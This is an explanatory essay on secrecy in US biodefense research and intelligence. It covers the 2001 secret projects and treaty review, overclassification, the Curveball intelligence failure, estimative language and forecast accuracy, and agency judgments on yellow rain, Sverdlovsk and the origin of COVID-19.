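The White House acknowledged the research on the day the story appeared. Its spokesman, Ari Fleischer, called the work purely defensive and consistent with international agreements, according to RFE/RL (2001). Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that other governments said little. Russia may have been an exception. The Acronym Institute (2001), a disarmament group, lists an Associated Press report that the anthrax plan worried Russians. The muted response is hard to interpret because the September 11 attacks came a week after the disclosures and dominated diplomacy for months.

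The projects had already affected American policy on the treaty. Weeks earlier, President Bush had rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain defensive research sites and open them to international inspectors. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that keeping the projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. When a reporter asked Clarke whether this was true, she replied "Absolutely not", but in the same answer she listed the exposure of American biodefense capabilities among the administration's objections to the draft.

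Reporters also pressed Clarke to say whether the disclosures had harmed the United States. She eventually said she did not think enough detail had come out to harm the program. Her answer covered only the program, not the country, and she declined to extend it to other classified projects. Still, it suggests that the government could have acknowledged the projects and their purpose earlier while keeping the detailed results secret.

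James Leonard, who led the delegation that negotiated the treaty, wanted more openness than that. He thought research on microbes or even munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, but that scientists and the public should be able to examine it. He warned that when a secret program is exposed, other countries ignore fine legal distinctions and assume the worst. From the description he heard, he judged the American research "foolish, but not illegal".

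### Threat characterization at NBACC

After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, the government made such research permanent. The new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick. DHS's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* calls it the department's first national laboratory. NBACC's staff analyse biological evidence from attacks, support intelligence assessments, and carry out threat characterization, which means studying what a biological agent could do if used as a weapon.

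Epstein's testimony helps explain why DHS would want such studies. Major attacks are rare, so the department has few past cases from which to predict the next one. It can use models to decide which threats deserve money, but the results may depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. Experiments can replace some of those assumptions with measurements.

If scientists may create any new threat to learn how to defend against it, they can justify almost any offensive experiment as protective. Epstein said that the treaty would have no meaning if governments could defend such work by saying they needed to "see what is possible". He also believed that the US program had too much else to do to waste resources on such speculation. He proposed that treaty reviewers require an agency to show that a project's results would directly inform a particular decision, or contribute to a particular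 capability, that improves protection.

The 2001 projects show how the test might work. The anthrax plan would probably pass, because the Pentagon would learn whether soldiers needed a different vaccine. The Nevada plant would pass if it was built to improve detection, as Clarke believed, but building it only to show that terrorists could do the same comes close to seeing what is possible. Clear Vision is harder to judge. The CIA wanted to know how much damage the Soviet bombs could do, but the public accounts do not identify a defensive decision that depended on the answer.

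Epstein discussed classified research at DHS, NBACC's parent department, at length, though he did not name NBACC. He told Congress that classified work makes up a much smaller share of US biodefense than many people suspect. The vast majority is unclassified research at the National Institutes of Health, which spends far more in the field than DHS does. He gave no figure for the classified share. But he predicted that classified DHS research would be "one of the most controversial parts" of the program. When an agency cannot show its work to a range of technical reviewers, independent observers or foreign colleagues, people will question whether the work is good science and sensible policy, as well as whether it is legal.

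### Suspicion, imitation and internal review

Critics of secret biodefense research fear a "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive work looks offensive to others and prompts them to start their own weapons programs. Jonathan Tucker debated this with Seth Carus and James Petro in the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* in 2006. Epstein accepted that the danger was at least a theoretical reason for openness, but he found the argument incomplete, because a country that suspected its rivals of developing germ weapons would do better to improve its defences than to build weapons. Citing Carus and Petro, he added that some governments had pursued such weapons without seeing any sign of a rival program. He thought the argument did not apply to terrorists at all, because Al Qaeda's interest in biological weapons had nothing to do with American research.

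There is some evidence for each side. Soviet officials cited their suspicions of Detrick to justify their own program, though those suspicions may have had little to do with the decision. The American reaction to the altered anthrax does not fully support either position. The Russian scientists published their work and called it peaceful, but the Pentagon was still alarmed enough to plan to make the same strain, so secrecy alone cannot explain the reaction. The Pentagon's aim was defensive, consistent with Epstein's reasoning, but a second country would have had the microbe as a result.

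The government's main answer to suspicion is that officials review each project for treaty compliance before and during the work. DHS had its own review process by 2007, and Epstein noted that it involved officials unconnected to the projects. But he warned that outsiders would never see an internal process as truly independent, however rigorous. He urged DHS to explain its reviews to the public and to let people with security clearances from outside the department, and even outside the government, examine classified projects.

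Epstein also wanted the United States to tell other countries more about its biodefense research, including some information that it could not give the public. He argued that the country has no military advantage to protect because it has no offensive program. That reasoning works well for a project's purpose and general methods, but less well for vulnerabilities, which a country without biological weapons still has good reason to hide.

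Treaty members can reassure each other through annual declarations about their biological research. According to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*, the United States left the project out of its declarations. If so, other governments had no chance to ask about it before the press did.

### NBACC and treaty review in 2026

A White House budget proposal would have halted research at NBACC in March 2018 and closed the building by that September, according to the trade publication Domestic Preparedness. The laboratory was still open in 2020, when DHS said it had more than 150 staff and described its research on COVID-19.

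Its recent funding is difficult to follow from budget requests. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* noted that DHS had compared its fiscal year 2027 request with a temporary funding level for 2026, rather than with the amounts Congress had enacted. An increase or cut listed in the request may therefore not be a change from what a program received.

Kadlec said in March 2026 that the United States remained in full compliance with its treaty obligations, much as Clarke had in 2001. Tune reported that an update to the Biodefense Posture Review, the Pentagon's assessment of its own readiness, was still to come. The *Interagency Agreement* between the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) and the National Institutes of Health describes Kadlec's office as both leading work on chemical and biological defence and ensuring compliance with international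 treaties. This dual role raises the same doubts about independence that Epstein expressed about DHS. The Pentagon does not run NBACC, so its assurances do not establish whether DHS now lets cleared outsiders review the laboratory's classified work.

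## Why are biological threat findings so often overclassified?

Overclassification means classifying information when the rules do not justify it, or at a higher level than they justify. Nobody has published a figure for how often this happens in biology. The belief that it is unusually common for biological findings is based on how intelligence agencies work and on a few documented cases. In the best-known case, American officials claimed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein had mobile factories for biological weapons.

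### How an ordinary fact becomes secret

Analysts classify a biological finding at the level that protects its source, even when the biology is harmless. Suppose an informant reports that a foreign laboratory has begun vaccinating its staff against anthrax. Nothing about the vaccine is secret, and American health officials might want to know about the vaccinations. But if only eight people knew about them, an American announcement would lead the laboratory's security service to question those eight. If the information came from a tapped phone, the staff would change phones.

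A summary inherits the classification markings of the report it draws on. Even if a health official leaves the informant out of a summary, the official must still keep the finding classified unless the agency that collected it agrees to a less sensitive version.

Classifying a fact to protect its source is justified while the fact could expose that person. It becomes overclassification once the fact could no longer expose the source, perhaps because a journal has published it or hundreds of people have learned it. An official reading the report often can't tell whether this has happened, because the report conceals where the information came from. The few people who know the source could tell, but their job is to protect that person.

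### Why officials choose the higher marking

An official who is unsure how to classify a finding has a safer career choosing the higher level, even though Obama's order advises the lower one. The order allows penalties for both leaks and overclassification, but a leak may appear in a newspaper and start an investigation, while needlessly marking a document Secret usually goes unnoticed.

Congress tried to change this with the *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010), but the act created only a mild incentive. It lets agency heads consider an employee's consistent and proper classification when they give cash awards, and it set no new penalty for needless secrecy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, an advocacy article from September 2026, proposed stronger measures, with financial penalties for senior leaders of agencies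 that habitually overclassify and possible awards for employees who successfully challenge a marking.

Far more classification markings are copied than decided on for the first time, so a mistake in an original decision can be repeated many times. A writer who copies a marking has little reason to question it and may not know why the first official chose it.

Several agencies may also have to agree before anyone can release a document. The Knight First Amendment Institute described cases in which the State Department approved a release and the CIA overruled it. The National Archives cannot declassify another agency's records on its own authority, so it sends them to the agency that wrote them, which may refer parts to still more agencies.

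A biological assessment could easily combine an informant's report, a military laboratory's measurements and health data from a third agency. If each agency can veto release, many such assessments can stay classified even when every agency usually favours release. For example, if four agencies each approved four out of five documents, and decided independently, all four would approve only about two in five. The vetoes help protect sources, since a reviewer from another agency may not recognize the detail that would identify an informant.

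### What the official evidence measures

The 9/11 Commission concluded that security requirements encouraged overclassification and "excessive compartmentation of information among agencies". Congress adopted that conclusion in the 2010 act and added that overclassification confuses officials about what they may share with states, cities and private companies. The act's findings cover the classification system as a whole, and they neither mention biology nor estimate what percentage of information is overclassified.

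The act also required the inspector general of each agency that classifies information to complete evaluations by September 2013 and September 2016. The inspectors general had to look for rules and habits that might cause persistent misclassification. Before the act, the Information Security Oversight Office had been solely responsible for overseeing the system, the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Inspectors General to Help Oversee Classification* (2010).

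The Information Security Oversight Office's most recent detailed figure comes from fiscal year 2024, when it reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common fault was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents gave the wrong period of secrecy or named the wrong authority. A document can have any of these faults and still deserve its classification, so the figure measures careless marking in a small sample. Four of the five agencies mainly used information classified by other agencies, and the office did not report results for biology separately.

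Totals of classification decisions don't measure overclassification, because they include justified decisions. The oversight office stopped reporting these totals after 2017 because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the data from agencies was poor and inconsistent.

The office nevertheless told the president in 2018 that the classification system was unsustainable and that too much classification "impedes the proper sharing of information necessary to respond to security threats", as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported. In August 2025 its director again listed overclassification among the system's longstanding problems. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on releasing historically important records, chose overclassification as a focus for 2025, but its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026)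 gives no estimate of how common the problem is.

The officials who know the classification system best agree that overclassification is widespread, but none of them has measured it. To find out whether biology is worse than other fields, reviewers who know both the science and the sources would have to examine a sample of biological documents.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and could make more. He held up a vial of powder to show how little of such a weapon could kill thousands of people. The National Security Archive, a private research group that publishes government documents, traced the claim to CIA data that came mainly, and indirectly, from one man.

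In February 2004, President Bush set up a commission to find out what had gone wrong with intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Its chairmen, federal appeals judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, told him in 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about those weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

Curveball was the agencies' codename for an Iraqi chemical engineer. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not let the Americans do so, saying he refused to speak to them. It passed what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that handled human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service sent out almost 100 of his reports, in which he said Iraq moved production units around to avoid inspectors.

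Before Curveball's reports arrived, the agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they stated with "high confidence" in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, that it did. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources, but apart from Curveball there were only three, and each had provided a single report. One took back his story in October 2003. The Defense HUMINT Service had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but his report still went into the estimate.

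After the invasion, American investigators found no mobile weapons factories. They concluded that two captured trailers, which the CIA had called probable germ plants, were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Curveball claimed he saw a fatal accident at a mobile plant in 1998, but his travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began.

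### Who knew about the doubts

Warnings about Curveball started early. In May 2000 an American official working with the CIA met him once to look for medical evidence that he had been exposed to a germ weapon, but the result was inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said that one reason Americans could not meet him was that he didn't speak English.

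By early 2001 the foreign service was reporting that it could not control him and did not know where he was. The CIA's specialists on Iraqi biological weapons received these messages, but analysts at other agencies did not. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his account.

The specialists also had physical evidence against him. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route that his mobile units supposedly used at one site. The specialists guessed that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them.

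In the autumn of 2002, a CIA division chief asked a representative of the foreign service for access to Curveball. The representative said Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and warned that the service would deny these doubts in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed this on to three CIA offices, but thought it was "no big deal". He assumed that other evidence supported the claim and did not know how much depended on Curveball.

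At a heated meeting on December 19, one of the division's managers argued that the CIA should not rely on the informant because nobody had properly checked his background. A weapons specialist replied that the informant's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The specialist won, and the next day an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, wrote a summary that played down the division's objections.

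The summary cited as evidence a replica of Curveball's design made by American contractors, and added "it works". Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, questioned that line after the commission published it. Aftergood (2006) reported in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* that Leitenberg had concluded the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Because the summary was secret in 2002, no outside expert could have asked to see the working model then.

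Witnesses disagree about whether the CIA's leaders heard the doubts. The division chief told the commission that he had warned McLaughlin in a meeting before Powell's speech. He also recalled a phone call the night before the speech in which he told George Tenet, the CIA's director, that the foreign intelligence service's reporting had problems. McLaughlin did not remember the meeting, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts, but found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told Powell, who had spent days with his staff trying to remove weak claims from the speech.

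### What source protection hid

Powell had the clearance to hear about Curveball's problems, so this was not just a matter of classifying a document too high. The CIA and its foreign partner kept what they knew about the source separate from what they reported about Iraq. Messages about his drinking and disappearances went only to his handlers and a few specialists. Senior officials received an estimate that attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources" and described him as a defector the agencies considered credible. The analysts apparently used "credible" to mean only that his story was technically plausible, but an outsider would have taken it as a judgment of the man.

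Anonymity also allowed the known fabricator's report to stay in use. The Defense HUMINT Service had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report or linked the warning to it. Analysts had to remember the warning and work out which reports came from him, which was not always clear from the text. One of the service's officials who knew about the warning attended two meetings on Powell's speech but said nothing, because he did not realize that the speech used the man's information.

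The foreign service had agreed to public use of Curveball's reports only if the Americans protected him as a source. Two days before the speech, the deputy director's aide asked CIA officers abroad where Curveball was and how people in the foreign country might react. He worried that the press would find Curveball or question his credibility. By then officials were treating publicity as a threat to the source and to the American case, but it might also have shown that the source was wrong.

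Secrecy explains only part of the failure. The CIA specialists knew about most of the warning signs and how heavily the estimate relied on Curveball, and they believed him anyway. The commission put most of the blame on the assumption that Iraq must have restarted its program. Because the agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991, analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign of successful deception. Wider sharing would have helped only if some of the new readers had not made the same assumption, though it would at least have given Powell the chance to cut the passage.

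The CIA was also slow to correct the record. Its officers first questioned Curveball directly in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports two months later. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* that analysts who had urged the agency to admit the mistake before then were forced out of their jobs. That gave other analysts a reason to keep quiet that was unrelated to protecting a source.

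### The case for protecting sources

Intelligence officers can point out that Curveball's family was in real danger, even if his story was false. Days before the speech, the CIA division that doubted him warned that his relatives in Iraq would be killed if his identity came out. Foreign services also share information on the condition that the recipient protects it. An agency that breaks that condition may lose the service's reports on other subjects, including reports that are true.

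Iraq's earlier weapons program shows how much an insider can add to what intelligence agencies know. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. They learned little more in the next four years, even with international inspectors in the country. In 1995 the inspectors confronted Iraq with records of suspicious imports. That August Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programs, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had produced more than 30,000 litres and had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

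Iraqi officials made that admission after both the inspectors' discovery and the defection, so Kamil does not deserve all the credit. Iraq also knew he had defected. The episode supports the argument that satellites and inspections can miss a large biological program, which makes people inside it unusually valuable as sources. They are more likely to talk if they trust an agency to protect them, and nobody can count how many have stayed silent because they lacked that trust.

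This argument justifies hiding who a source is, but it is a weaker reason to hide how reliable he is. In its public report, the commission withheld the name of the foreign service and almost everything about one of the four sources, but still showed how the agencies had deceived themselves. It is harder to discuss a source's reliability without exposing him while he is still in danger, since a detail such as a recent dismissal might identify him. But the agencies could have told Powell, without identifying the source, that the claim depended on one man they had never properly questioned.

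### Reforms and reversals in 2025 and 2026

Recent reforms have focused on technology and old records. The Public Interest Declassification Board gained new members in 2025 and heard from agencies testing AI tools to speed up declassification. The CIA demonstrated software it uses to prepare records for release. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, showed the board a searchable online version of its consolidated classification guide. The online version could reduce mistakes when employees choose a marking, though the guide itself could still require too much secrecy.

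The board also pressed for the release of 9/11 Commission records, including a 7,000-word summary of intelligence on Al Qaeda and 17 interview transcripts. The commission, which had criticized overclassification, wanted the public to see these records, but they were still secret more than two decades later.

In July 2026, President Trump said that one of his appointees, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, quoted a former official who thought Pulte could release a lot if he did not care about "getting people killed" or harming relations with other countries. A single official with that power could bypass the vetoes that delay release, but also the people who know which detail would expose a source.

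The Knight First Amendment Institute instead asked Congress for a law that would define "damage to the national security" more strictly, building on a bipartisan bill from 2024. In the late 1990s, a commission on government secrecy had already urged Congress to put the classification rules into law, but Congress largely ignored the recommendation. The institute also proposed that agencies report their classification costs each year and spend a sum equal to 10 percent of them on declassification.

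In November 2026 the Defense Department introduced a new system to manage its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Better software may help staff find and mark documents, but people have to judge whether an informant would still be in danger if a health department learned what he had reported.

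## How do intelligence judgments differ from scientific findings?

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, but their estimate did not explain what the phrase meant. Analysts express uncertain judgments in set phrases like this one, known as estimative language. Scientists who publish an uncertain result also publish their method and data, so that others can check how uncertain it is. Intelligence analysts usually can't show outsiders their evidence, so outsiders have to rely much more on the phrases to tell how uncertain a judgment is.

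### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned in a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

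In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that he then put the same question to the rest of the board. All of them had agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of attack to an 80 percent chance.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table that assigned odds to phrases. They started with 11 phrases but decided their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they cut the list to five. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate and banned phrases such as "serious possibility".

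Some colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that he was giving ordinary language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent admitted this but deplored it, and he gave up trying to get the agencies to agree on a vocabulary.

Vague wording also caused misunderstanding outside the CIA. Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners put the chance of success at about thirty percent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought that meant the odds were good, but the general who wrote the report said he had expected people to read it as "not too good".

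### Probability and confidence in the current rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now gives analysts two interchangeable sets of fixed phrases for expressing likelihood, listed in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
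| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts rate confidence on a separate scale of low, moderate or high. The rating describes the basis for a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analysts understand the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

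The directive does not define the three levels, but the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the agencies, prints its own criteria. In its usual wording, high confidence requires good information from several sources, while low confidence means the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility.

Researchers at the National Intelligence University concluded in a paper completed in 2019 and released in 2024 that the confidence scale was not working well. All the agencies gave most weight to the quality of their sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance that someone was deceiving them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior officials who read the assessments found the levels confusing.

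The NIU researchers also questioned whether analysts could fully separate the two scales. For example, they called it nonsensical to judge an invasion "almost certain" with low confidence. An analyst with such poor evidence has no basis for being almost certain. Analysts with low confidence should therefore avoid probabilities near the extremes, but they can still judge an event "likely".

### An outbreak in a port town

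Suppose 56 people in a foreign port town catch a fever that normally affects sheep. Analysts consider two explanations, a shipment of infected animals and an accident at a veterinary laboratory. They write, "The shipment is the likely cause. We have low confidence in this judgment."

In the first sentence, the analysts put the chance that the shipment was responsible at between 55 and 80 percent, which leaves a substantial chance that the laboratory was. The second sentence describes their evidence, which is one customs record and a story from a dock worker whom nobody has met.

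Low confidence means that new evidence could change the odds a lot. The analysts might raise their estimate to 90 percent if hospital records showed that the first patients had unloaded the sheep, or lower it to 20 percent if the records showed that the patients worked at the laboratory. If complete records showed that the first patients had visited both places, the analysts might still say "likely", but with high confidence, because further records would probably not change their minds.

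A health minister choosing which site to inspect first needs the odds. The confidence level is more useful for deciding whether to act now or wait for better evidence. A reader who merges the two sentences may conclude that the shipment probably wasn't the cause, the opposite of what the analysts meant.

### What a reader can check

An epidemiologist who studied the same outbreak would publish how she found the patients, what she counted as a case, and when and where each person fell ill. If 70 percent of the 56 patients had handled sheep, she might add an error bar from about 58 to 82 percent. Another scientist could repeat the calculation, question her definition of a case, or visit the town to look for patients she missed. Reviewers would examine the paper before publication, although they rarely redo the work and often miss mistakes.

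Her error bar would cover only the chance variation from studying a small number of people, not the error introduced if the authorities had sent the laboratory's staff to a different hospital. Analysts are supposed to consider that kind of deception when they choose a confidence level, but they have no formula for doing so.

Under ODNI's directive, analysts must meet many of the standards that journals set for scientists. They must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, identify what new information would change their judgment, and explain any changes to earlier judgments. A cleared reader with access to the full assessment can check all of this. The public may see only a conclusion and a confidence level, in which case outsiders can check whether the wording is consistent and whether any forecast came true, but not whether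 the sources were good.

Analysts also have less freedom than scientists to wait for better data. The directive requires them to deliver judgments in time to be useful and not to avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. Some judgments are therefore likely to rest on thin evidence, and the honest way to label them is with a low confidence level.

### How readers interpret the phrases

The CIA has known since the 1960s that Kent's board was not unusual in disagreeing about what expressions of likelihood mean. Wark's survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but disagreed widely about many other expressions.

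Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described an experiment with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing probability, and gave the percentage they thought each phrase meant. They agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the others.

A table of official definitions helps only if readers consult it, and few people would look up a word as common as "likely". Psychologists have instead asked people what such terms already meant to them, then chosen a few whose meanings overlapped little. Intelligence analysts understood each other better with a list made this way than with their organization's existing guidelines.

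Writing the percentage next to the phrase would be simpler still. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar in 1976, using percentages for its judgments and letters for its confidence in the sources, but dropped the experiment. Percentages can also make rough estimates look more exact than they are, as Kent's opponents feared.

### How accurate the forecasts are

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) tested the forecasts of one intelligence unit that did attach numbers to them. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) reports that the unit was part of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat and covered the Middle East and Africa. Barnes had worked at the secretariat.

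The researchers collected forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 and had experts find out what had happened, which gave them 1,514 forecasts to score. In 94 percent of these, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't.

Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

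Their main fault was too much caution. Events they called 75 percent likely happened more often than that, and events they considered unlikely happened less often than they expected. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. The typical gap between forecast and actual frequency was 12.7 percentage points. The researchers reduced it to 4.6 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75 percent to 90. They chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

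Some forecasts were too vague to score: about 16 percent used words such as "could" or "might" with no number, and about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving these out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they counted every "could" or "might" as a 50 percent forecast, the Brier score worsened only to 0.097. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated verbal phrases into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found good accuracy and too much caution.

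American reports are harder to score because they usually contain no numbers. One study that compared these reports with a prediction market inside the US agencies relied on experts to infer the probability each report implied. The critique *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* pointed out that these estimates closely matched the experts' own forecasts, so they may not have measured what the reports meant.

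These results are encouraging, but they come from political forecasts that soon proved right or wrong. Analysts who judge what caused a past outbreak may never learn whether they were right.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. The government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal toxins on villages in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft and making people ill. When Haig spoke, the physical evidence came from one sample of leaf and stem, in which an American university laboratory had found the toxins.

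Scientists who examined other samples found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had mixed the pollen with the toxin. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard critic of Detrick, and several colleagues proposed instead that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when bees digest them. In Thailand in 1984, the team saw bees produce showers of yellow droppings. British and US Army laboratories tested many more samples without confirming the toxins.

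Outsiders could challenge the claim because part of the evidence was physical. They could examine the spots and publish what they found, but they had no comparable way to check the secret intelligence. The bee explanation accounts for the spots better than for the illnesses and deaths that refugees reported, and some analysts still believe that attacks of some kind took place. The US government has never withdrawn its accusation, although most scientists who have studied the samples reject it.

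### Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that people had inhaled anthrax that escaped from a military laboratory in the city. After hearing the Soviet explanation from Soviet doctors, Meselson considered it plausible for much of the 1980s.

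After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to investigate. The researchers interviewed survivors and victims' families and worked out where people had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that anthrax from the laboratory had caused the outbreak.

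The agencies had been right about the escape years before scientists could publish a convincing test of it. They had sources that academics lacked, while Meselson had relied partly on what Soviet officials chose to tell him. But the 1994 map was evidence of the escape that readers could examine for themselves, without having to trust American intelligence. The map could not show what the laboratory had been making or why. To learn that, the agencies still needed people who had worked inside the Soviet program.

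### The agencies' judgments on COVID-19

American agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Their most recent joint statement to become public is a National Intelligence Council memo of January 17, 2025, which the non-profit group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit in June 2026. The group's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reported that the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favoring a laboratory or research-related incident. The council and four other agencies still favored natural infection from an animal. All the agencies considered both explanations plausible.

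ODNI released a less redacted version in November 2026. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, published in a newsletter that openly favors the laboratory explanation, quotes the confidence levels. The table combines these positions with those in the government's public summaries from 2021 and 2023.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
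| CIA | Research-related incident, since January 2025 (previously undecided) | Low |
| National Intelligence Council | Natural contact with an animal | Low in 2021 |
| Four unnamed agencies | Natural contact with an animal | Low in 2021 |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided in June 2023 | None given |

According to the January 2025 memo, two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of "new reporting". ODNI blacked out the agencies' names and the reasons, so the 2021 confidence levels in the table may be out of date.

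Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, ordered the review that led the CIA to change its judgment on the origin of SARS-CoV-2, and the CIA's director, William Burns, told analysts to take a more definite position, The Washington Times (2025) reported. John Ratcliffe, who succeeded Burns under President Trump, published the result in his first days in office. He had already said publicly that he believed the virus came from a laboratory, but his views alone cannot explain the change, since Biden's officials ordered the review. A source told NBC News that the analysts had reviewed existing information rather than new intelligence, according to ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025).

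James Erdman, a CIA officer, told a Senate committee in May 2026 about an earlier change in the agency's judgment. Rational Ground's *646 Covid FOIA Receipts*, from the same newsletter as Hart's article, quoted his claim that between August 12 and 17, 2021, the CIA had moved from favoring a laboratory incident to having no agreed position. Erdman said his task force found no reason for the change in the documents available to it. If the CIA recorded no reason anywhere, it broke the rule that analysts must explain changes in their judgments, but the task force may not have had every relevant document.

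### How people read "low confidence"

In its announcement, the CIA did not specify how much more likely it considered one explanation than the other. If there are only two explanations, "more likely" could mean any probability above 50 percent, including some that the directive would call "roughly even chance".

News reports differed in how they presented the CIA's "low confidence" qualification. Axios (2025) introduced the assessment by giving the CIA's preferred explanation without a confidence level. FOX 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) included the phrase but presented it as the CIA's doubt about its own conclusion. The Washington Times (2025) said the phrase indicated inconclusive or contradictory evidence, which is closest to the official meaning.

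The agencies had made the phrase harder to understand by ignoring their own rule against stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. In the public summary of their 2021 review, most agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably" was not genetically engineered. The January 2025 memo followed the rule by stating the CIA's confidence in a separate sentence, but ODNI blacked out that sentence in the June 2026 release and left the CIA's conclusion visible. The CIA had announced its low confidence 17 months earlier, so it is unclear what the redaction protected.

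Analysts who make a "low confidence" judgment do hold a view, even though their evidence is roughly comparable to a scientific result too weak to publish. A biologist who makes that comparison may wrongly conclude that they had no view. When the Energy Department's low-confidence judgment leaked in 2023, many virologists had a more basic objection. The department had published no data, so they could not tell whether its judgment rested on a new measurement or a different reading of known facts.

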